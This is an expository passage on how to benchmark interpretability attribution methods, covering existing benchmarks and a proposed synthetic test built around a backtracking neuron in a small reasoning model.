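Researchers can compare attribution methods most reliably on networks whose mechanisms they already know. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, released in 2025, scores methods on short tasks, including GPT-2's choice between two names, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. One part tests how well methods identify the components that matter for a task, and another tests how well they find where the network stores a particular variable. In the second part, SAE features did no better than the individual numbers in the activation vector, while directions trained with labels did best.

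These tasks end in a short answer, so the benchmark does not cover reasoning traces. Even for short tasks, a "known" mechanism often comes from an earlier study. *ADAG* reproduces the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin that researchers had found with other graphs. However, graphs that all hold attention fixed could agree and still share an error.

*ChainSearch* comes closest for reasoning, since researchers can calculate at every step whether its small models need to backtrack. They can use this to check a probe of the task's state, but it doesn't show the mechanism by which the model decides to backtrack. For a benchmark that tests this, researchers could build a small model in which a known neuron raises the score of "Wait" when two intermediate results disagree, and add a second neuron that tracks the disagreement but affects nothing. An attribution method would pass if it found the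 first neuron and rejected the second, and still did so after researchers added a backup for the first.
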